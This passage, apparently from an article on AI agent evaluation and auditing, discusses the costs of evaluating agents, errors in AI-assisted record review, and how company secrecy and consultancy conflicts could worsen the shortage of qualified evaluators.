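AI tools can read some of the agents' records for evaluators, but *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that these tools need evaluating too, as the errors in METR's Hugging Face analysis showed. The paper also reports that evaluating several of the agents on one hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage fees.

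The companies' concern for secrecy could make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that they have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks, but it would also stop evaluators from using their knowledge of several companies to spot what one is doing badly, a benefit Brundage and colleagues expect from auditing. A waiting period between assignments would protect secrets with less damage, although even that would idle some of the few qualified people. Large consultancies could supply staff much faster than the nonprofits can, but many, like Accenture, will want to sell other services to the companies they audit.
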